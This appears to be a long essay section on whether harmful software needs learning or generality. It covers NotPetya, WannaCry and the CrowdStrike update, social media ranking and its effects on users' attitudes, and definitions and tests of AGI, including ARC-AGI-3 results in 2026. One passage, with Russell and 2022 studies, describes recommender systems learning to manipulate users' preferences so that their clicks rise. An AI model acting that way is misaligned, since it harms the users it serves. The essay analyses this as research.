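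### WannaCry and what an attacker loses by using fixed software

WannaCry had shown a weakness of fixed software six weeks before NotPetya. It was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. On May 12, 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Five emergency departments had to divert patients, and NHS England estimated that staff cancelled more than 19,000 appointments because of the attack. The health department does not know what the disruption cost, so the British figures are not enough to determine whether WannaCry passed the threshold.

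That evening a security researcher stopped WannaCry. Before locking a machine, the program tried to contact a particular web address, and if it got an answer it did nothing further. The researcher registered the address, which nobody owned. After that, WannaCry could still infect machines but no longer locked them. The copies already spreading could not remove the web address check, though their creators could have written a new version without it.

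A patch relies on the same rigidity. Once a computer had Microsoft's patch for the flaw that WannaCry used, repeated attacks through that flaw would all fail. The health service's technology agency had sent urgent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had either failed to do so or was running a version of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

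NotPetya was harder to stop because its creators had given it a second way to spread, using stolen passwords. This was also the closest it came to adapting, since the passwords it found on one machine changed which others it could enter. But its procedure for finding and using passwords stayed the same. A fixed program can get past defences its creators foresaw, but unlike malware that adapts to each target, it has to be rewritten to get past others.

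### How much of the claim survives

Both NotPetya and the CrowdStrike file were extremely narrow, and neither could learn a new task. NotPetya needed no human approval after the attackers released it, and the CrowdStrike file took effect automatically when it arrived. They differed from the game programs in their reach. Software can therefore cause large harm without learning or generality.

A defender of the claim could answer that people did NotPetya's learning for it. The attackers picked a program that Ukrainian businesses relied on, broke into its update system, and could use their backdoors to gather information about victims' networks before releasing NotPetya. This is a fair objection to using NotPetya as a counterexample, because the people behind the fixed software could adapt. It doesn't apply to CrowdStrike, where nobody was studying a target and the damage came from a miscount.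 Even in NotPetya's case, the program did great harm after all the learning had stopped.

A better defence of fixed software is that, although it can do serious harm, people can find out why it failed and repair it once. The CrowdStrike update supports this. The file triggered the same error on every machine it crashed, so engineers could explain the failure by examining a single crash. By July 27 CrowdStrike was using a tool that counts the fields whenever it builds the software, and the company describes the July scenario as "now incapable of recurring". It also began to release rule files in stages. A system that rewrites its own weights while in use would be much harder to repair this way, since two copies might fail for different reasons and, as noted in the Oxford post on continual learning, nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

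But this defence applies only to repeat incidents, and both programs did their damage the first time. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, which is quick by human standards but was far too slow to prevent the damage. A repair also has to reach the machines that need it. The patch against WannaCry existed for about two months before the attack, but the health department had no formal way to check whether hospitals had installed it. CrowdStrike's assurance also covers only this particular miscount, not other mistakes its engineers might make.

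Repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. NotPetya's ransom demands and the crashes caused by the CrowdStrike update were easy to notice because they stopped people from working. Engineers get no such signal from software that harms its users a little at a time while appearing to work.

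## Social media feeds: narrow systems that keep learning from their users

A social media feed is the list of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (Twitter until 2023). A recommender system picks and orders the posts. Netflix uses the same kind of program to suggest films. The system is narrow because it only ranks items, but unlike NotPetya and the CrowdStrike file, it keeps learning from its users' reactions after release.

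### How a feed ranks posts

In August 2026, X published the code for its main feed, including the numerical weight of each kind of reaction, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs exactly this code, but the published steps match the pattern that computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described across the major platforms in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

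When a user opens the X app, the program gathers candidate posts. According to X's overview, some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a worldwide pool. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces a request through the code, reports that the user sees 35 of a few thousand candidates.

A neural network then makes about 60 predictions for each candidate, such as how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, follow its author or report it. It bases them on how similar users responded to similar posts. The program multiplies each prediction, usually the probability of an action, by its own weight and adds the results to get one score, as Samuel's checkers program did with features of the board. X's staff choose these weights, while training sets the ones inside the network. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The weights apply to predictions about this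 user, not to counts of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score if the weight were small.

Suppose three imaginary posts compete for the top of a feed, and only likes and replies matter.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 5 | Score if a reply counts 0.5 |
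|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's dog | 20% | 1% | 0.150 | 0.105 |
| News about a local school | 8% | 3% | 0.190 | 0.055 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 4% | 6% | 0.320 | 0.050 |

With X's weights, the insult scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.32 and comes first. If X's staff counted a reply no more than a like, the order would reverse, even with the same user and predictions. If the network also predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report on the insult, the negative weight for reports would subtract 0.234 points and move the insult from first place to last.

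The program then adjusts the scores. For instance, it takes a quarter off the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and it lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that no single author fills the feed.

The user's reactions affect later feeds in two ways. The program gives the network a record of the user's recent actions, so an evening spent arguing can alter the next feed without changing the network's weights. The company also trains the network on what users did, which does change its weights. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute analysis of an earlier release of the code, Narayanan notes that this training makes the code alone a poor guide to what people see. Most of the ranking depends on patterns the network has learned from users' behaviour.

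A social media feed creates a feedback loop in which the program chooses posts, people react, and the program uses their reactions to choose more posts. The people who write posts learn as well. Narayanan cites research that found US politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Unlike AlphaZero, which could play millions of games without changing the rules of chess, a feed can change both the people it learns from and the posts it has to choose among.

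### Can a feed raise its score by changing its users?

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell cites social media as a case where this has already happened. He writes that feed algorithms "learn to optimize click-through by manipulating human preferences", with disastrous results for democracy. His book *Human Compatible* argues that a program rewarded for each click can either find posts the user already likes or turn the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable. The program would only need to repeat whatever had led to more clicks, without understanding politics or intending anything. The same worry applies to language models that developers train on users' approval.

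Russell's argument goes further than two other claims that people often make about feeds:

- Feeds select for existing tastes. A gardener sees gardening posts because they are what the gardener already clicks on.
- Feeds shift tastes. After months of political posts the gardener wants more politics, whether or not this benefits the company.
- Training optimises feeds to shift tastes. The program comes to favour certain posts because of the change they produce in the gardener.

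The difference between shifting tastes and being optimised to shift them depends on how far ahead the program's reward extends. Let *u*ₜ stand for a user's tastes at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the post the program shows, and *r*(*u*ₜ, *a*ₜ) for the chance of a click. The post may also change the user, so the tastes at the next step, *u*ₜ₊₁, depend on both *u*ₜ and *a*ₜ. A short-sighted program picks the post with the highest *r* now. A far-sighted one maximises the total over many steps:

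*r*(*u*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*u*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*u*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A user might click on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of political arguments, but on 50% of the arguments after seeing 20 of them. Over 100 posts, gardening would yield 30 clicks, while political arguments would yield 44: 4 from the first 20 posts and 40 from the other 80. The short-sighted program would show this user only gardening posts because they are more likely to get the next click, whereas a far-sighted program that has learned how such users change would show only political arguments.

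*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that strategies of this kind are "bound to arise" as companies train feeds for long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested the idea on simulated users. In one comparison, a recommender trained only for engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the users' final tastes but −0.08 when judged by their original ones, so it had done well only by changing their tastes. With a penalty for such shifts, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not be willing to accept.

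The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but its users changed according to rules the researchers wrote. X's published formula mostly leaves out long-term effects, since it predicts reactions to one post at a time. But it also includes the chance that the user will follow the post's author, and following someone changes later feeds.

A company's own tests could also favour feeds that shift users' tastes, even if nobody intends it. Platforms try changes on a random group of users and count how many keep opening the app. If one version of a feed made people more dependent on it, the company would tend to keep that version. This could plausibly lead to the outcome Russell describes, but there is no direct evidence that it has done so on any platform, so his claim about optimisation is stronger than the evidence supports.

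### Facebook's 2018 ranking change and Myanmar

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions". Its stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Narayanan pieced the formula together from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. The formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. If only these two reactions counted, a post with a 2% chance of a reshare would score 0.6 and outrank one with a 50% chance of a like, which would score 0.5.

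In 2019 Facebook realised that posts which spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach, the opposite of what the company had intended. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 but kept that of a comment high. Narayanan suspects that this also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. A former social media producer described deliberately using this method at Fox News.

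The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's formula rewarded but weaker evidence of how much division it caused, because the posts and the news were changing at the same time. The episode resembles Wiener's bottle factory, which met its output target but ruined its owner. People chose the weight of 30, and the network learned on its own which posts would earn reshares, including those that provoked outrage.

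The worst violence linked to Facebook came before this change. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh within a year, and it considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and it found the company's response slow and ineffective.

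The deaths far exceed the threshold for large harm, but how much the feed contributed to them is unknown. The UN mission did not measure how much violence Facebook posts had led to, and called for an independent investigation of that question. It also did not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of letting people who wanted to spread hatred reach millions of others. The 2018 formula cannot have caused killings in 2017, although Facebook was already using machine learning to rank posts by then. Myanmar is therefore strong evidence that a platform's reach can be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that learning from users adds to the danger.

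### What the experiments found

Randomised experiments can separate a feed's effect from other influences on its users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several during the 2020 US election, and the results appeared in 2023. One ran for three months with more than 20,000 users on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. This changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes other Facebook experiments that showed users fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. These did not make people less polarised either.

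These results are evidence against a large, quick effect that disappears when the ranking stops, but they are weaker evidence that ranking never mattered. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that people on the chronological feed could still see posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. The participants had also used the ranked feed before the experiment, so any lasting influence could already have occurred.

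Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this second possibility by studying the switch in both directions. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved to the right on several political questions. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, though that part of the experiment had three times as many people.

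The reason may be whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a return to the chronological feed. This could explain both Gauthier and colleagues' results and Meta's. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

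Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in either direction on affective polarisation, or hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Two experiments that changed the content of ranked feeds did find an effect.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which picked out posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder.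 The researchers equate these shifts with about three years of change in such feelings across American society. The experiment also affected people's anger and sadness while they were using the feed, but these effects did not appear in the survey afterwards.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings, most of which favoured posts likely to bridge political divides. On average, these rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, but had no effect on well-being or support for partisan violence. The effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week, which is evidence against the idea that such effects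 build up steadily. But the two studies used different rankings, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

The experiments probably disagree about polarisation because they changed different things. A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly. The platform and the year also affect the results. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that engagement rose in about a third of the months studied, even though ranking is meant to increase engagement.

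Together, the experiments are good evidence that feeds can shift people's attitudes and whom they follow. They do not show that training optimises feeds to do so, because the effects on attitudes could be by-products of a program that only predicts the next click. None of the experiments compared a feed that keeps learning with a frozen copy of the same feed, so they measure the effect of ranking as a whole.

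### Human demand, business aims and weak moderation

A common reply is that the software gets too much of the blame. People liked gossip and outrage long before anyone ranked posts, companies decide what to reward, and moderators decide what stays up.

The point about demand is partly right. Narayanan argues that many of social media's problems come from people and algorithms acting on each other, so it is a mistake to ask which one is responsible. But people don't always want what they react to. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which 715 X users answered a questionnaire about their values. Their ranked feeds were more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with their values than posts that matched them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political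 tweets the algorithm selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content, but might have strengthened echo chambers, where people mostly see views they share.

Business aims explain why companies keep rankings they know to be harmful. In early 2021 Facebook trained a model to identify posts that users would call "bad for the world". Ranking such posts lower reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so the company adopted a weaker version. Owners can also have aims beyond business. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared ranked and chronological feeds from real Twitter users and found that the ranked feed gave Elon Musk, the platform's owner, disproportionately more exposure. A safer feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people spent slightly less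 time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X.

Moderation matters most in the case of Myanmar. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. More reviewers could have removed many of the posts, however the feed ranked them.

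All this weakens the case for blaming learning alone, but it cannot account for the experimental results. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned feeds to people using the same platform, with the same owner and moderators, and the ranking still changed some participants' opinions.

### Small effects on many people

A feed is a narrow system. It can only choose among posts that people have written, and ranking one post above another usually has a trivial effect. It also predicts individual behavior poorly. According to Narayanan, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms. Its influence comes from making an enormous number of these choices without anyone approving them, and from learning which ones get a response.

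The shift in views about the Trump investigations was 5.5 percentage points. If it held for a million similar people who switched feeds, about 55,000 more of them would consider the investigations unacceptable. Whether that counts as harm depends partly on one's politics, and it is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. It would still be a large change in public opinion, and it could happen without any single post causing it or anyone at the company choosing it.

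Such a change is hard for the company to detect. It usually tests a new ranking by comparing users who receive it with users who do not, but if the ranking damages politics or journalism, both groups are affected. The change is also hard to reverse. CrowdStrike's engineers could withdraw their faulty file and repair the computers it had crashed. A social media company can restore an old copy of its network, but that does not erase what users have learned from the feed. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's ranking off, users kept following the accounts they had followed because of it.

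## Two tests of generality and learning: a ten-part score and ARC-AGI-3

A social media feed learns constantly, but it can only rank posts. People who fear software that learns are usually thinking of a system that could take on a task nobody had prepared it for. Deciding whether such systems exist requires a definition of generality and a way to measure it.

Researchers use "generality" to mean either how many kinds of task a system already does well or how little experience it needs to learn an unfamiliar one. A retired doctor who speaks four languages has great breadth, but may need weeks to learn a card game that a ten-year-old picks up in an afternoon. Similarly, the program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person, but it needed millions of practice games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime.

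A broad system that could not learn might help with many kinds of attack, but only in ways its training had covered. One that learns quickly could also deal with a defence it had never encountered.

### Performance in every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. Their formula adds up the agent's performance in all of them:

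Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

- *π* is the agent, written as a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- *μ* is one environment, and *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that their total never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
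- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments have a small *K*.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose a simple environment takes 5 bits to simulate and a complicated one takes 15, though real ones would take far more. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/32,768. An agent that is perfect in the complicated environment and useless everywhere else scores about 0.00003, while one that gets half marks in the simple environment alone scores about 0.016, 512 times as much. Specialists therefore do badly, and AlphaZero's chess network would score almost nothing.

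Nobody can calculate this score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out *K* for every environment. If one could, someone could use it to write a program, perhaps only 10,000 bits long, that goes through all environments in order, finds the first whose *K* is more than a million bits, and simulates it. Then 10,000 bits would be enough to simulate an environment that needs more than a million, which is a contradiction. *K* also depends on the programming language, so two researchers who chose different languages could rank the same agents differently. In practice, people can only test agents on a sample of environments, and the result depends on the sample.

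The formula is still useful for thinking about learning, because the rule *π* never changes. An agent that pulls a lever, gets nothing and tries another lever follows the same rule both times, and behaves differently the second time only because its history is longer. In a frozen language model, likewise, the weights fix the rule and the input contains the history. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a system can therefore learn fast without changing its weights.

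### Ten abilities of equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. It scores ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human intelligence tests.

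| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
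| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

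GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI on this scale (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57). It was excellent at mathematics but scored zero in every part of long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as naming a person the user introduced yesterday and laying out a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this weakness to amnesia, because the model has to learn its user's situation again in every conversation.

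"A Definition of AGI" does not accept a very long input or a document search as a substitute for memory. It calls these "capability contortions", uses of one strength to hide a weakness, and argues that they fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context. This standard is reasonable for judging what a mind should be able to do, but it is less useful for judging what a product can do, because software that saves notes between sessions could answer several of the memory questions without any change to the model's weights.

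GPT-5 also scored zero on "adaptation", a much smaller item worth a single point within on-the-spot reasoning. The example given for this item is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a hidden rule and is told only whether each choice was right. ARC-AGI-3 later tested this ability at much greater length.

The equal weights have a large effect on the total. GPT-5 averages 63.3% on the nine abilities other than memory storage. If memory storage has weight *w* and the others share the rest equally, the total is:

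score = (1 − *w*) × 63.3%

This gives the published 57% when *w* is 10%, and 44% when *w* is 30%. Counting only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would give 97%. Depending on the weights, the total could be anything from 0% (counting only memory storage) to 100% (counting only mathematics). Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a zero for memory, so they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

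Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an ordinary average at all, since it lets brilliance at mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Each *s* is the score for one ability. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more. For a system with two abilities, scored at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) is 30%, and the harmonic mean (*p* = −1) is 18%. Fourati averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

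The 24% looks more exact than it is. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, but it would be about 39% if zeros were replaced with 1%. Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scores 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. But there is no reason to expect percentages on two different tests to match.

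The two averages also give different estimates of how much memory would add. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Which figure is more realistic depends on the job, because managing a building project requires remembering last week far more than translating a letter does.

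Hendrycks and colleagues list results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from 2025 and doesn't represent the state of AI at the end of 2026.

### Chollet's definition and games without instructions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

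The foundation's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. These puzzles became less informative once models could train on huge numbers of similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' usual numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This strongly suggests that its training data included such puzzles.

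For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's designers built 135 small video games and kept 110 of them private. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. In one game, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out what the keys do and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

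The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught, so a player who passed those by luck soon gets stuck.

ARC Prize states that humans score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The score therefore means that each game can be finished by some ordinary people, but a typical person would not finish all of them.

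### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², where *h*/*a* counts as at most 1.15

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI used, and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that uses 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%, and one that uses 40 actions scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, in this case 100 actions, so an AI that finishes the level on its last allowed action scores 4%.

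Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error unprofitable. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others. (The formula as printed allows a level score of 132%, while the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference has little effect, because a separate rule prevents any game from scoring above 100%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores:

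(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15 ≈ 47%

The final score is the average over all games. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the test measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it does between moves.

### From below 1% to 100% in 2026

The best model at the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that matched the human baseline on the tutorial level of four of the 55 games, and completed nothing else, would score 0.48%.

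In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces from two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Both models usually noticed what a key did but failed to use that knowledge in a plan. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container and had seen by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. In another game, Opus won the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, but it failed the second level, which required a correct understanding.

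The scores rose quickly from July. The table shows results on one of the private sets of games, which contains 55.

| 2026 | Model | With its own notes only | With its reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
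| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns of scores differ in the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes between moves. The other harness uses features provided by the model's developer to also keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long histories.

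ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the details for September. With its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions used even after AI could finish the games.

People were still much cheaper. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they finished. Astra learned from fewer moves than people did but needed a great deal of computing.

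TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December figures and adds that the foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, which will require AI systems to come up with new ideas. The winning entry in a separate competition for open-source programs that run offline scored 72.56%, so the ability is no longer limited to the largest companies' models.

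The blog post *Continual Learning* responded to the ten-part score, which included a zero for memory storage, by arguing that nobody could forecast when AI would gain an ability on which it had made no measurable progress. That is fair, but it doesn't mean the ability is far away. ARC-AGI-3 scores had also shown almost no progress by May, and four months later the best was 99.9%.

### Did the model learn, or the software around it?

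The harness, the software around Astra, made the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, since the model was the same. It let Astra keep its earlier reasoning but supplied no knowledge of the games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9% to the harness, but even with only its own notes, Astra scored eight times as much as the best model in July.

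When ARC Prize also tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, losing access to its earlier reasoning lowered its scores far more than reasoning less about each move. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level when it kept that reasoning, even with extra reasoning switched off. When it kept only its notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

The case for crediting the software is stronger for some results from July. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raised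 the score somewhat. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several similar systems at 99% or more, one of which cost only $400 to run.

But the public games are easier than the private ones, and harness designers can study them in advance. A harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. When a harness works that unevenly, its designers have probably done some of the learning themselves, much as NotPetya's creators studied their victims before releasing a program that could not study them itself. This objection applies much less to Astra's results, which came from private games and a harness that contained no advice about them.

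### What a frozen model can learn during a game

Neither harness in ARC Prize's tests changes a model's weights, so Astra had the same weights on the last move of a game as on the first, when it did not know what any key did. Nobody told it the rules, so it must have learned them from the results of its own moves. This is in-context learning, and the test provides unusually clear evidence for it because it also measures how many moves the learning took.

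Astra's notes partly show how it worked. It reduced each screen to a shorthand of its own, listing objects, positions and rules. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes to coloured mechanisms in the order Astra needed to make them. In a separate experiment that allowed it to run code, Astra played through a maze with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

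The models that failed in May also had frozen weights and could keep notes, but by September models were better at using their experience. This is evidence that a model with frozen weights can still adapt to new situations. A developer can train a model to be good at learning, freeze its weights, and release a system that works out unfamiliar rules faster than most people.

Astra's developer may have trained it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns about this, and outsiders cannot rule it out. If it happened, the score would be weaker evidence of Astra's generality, since Astra might learn quickly only in small puzzle games. The score would still be evidence that Astra learned during the test, because each private game has its own rules. Practice on other games could have taught Astra how to investigate a new game, but not what its keys did.

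The consultancy Forrester says of Astra, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that "the learning dies with the run". Forrester still concludes that AGI has arrived, but its definition only requires a system to act effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also requires a model to remember things from one day to the next. Researchers disagree about whether such memory requires updating the model's weights.

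### What the games leave out

The games are closed, with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize itself says such games do not represent the complexity of the real world.

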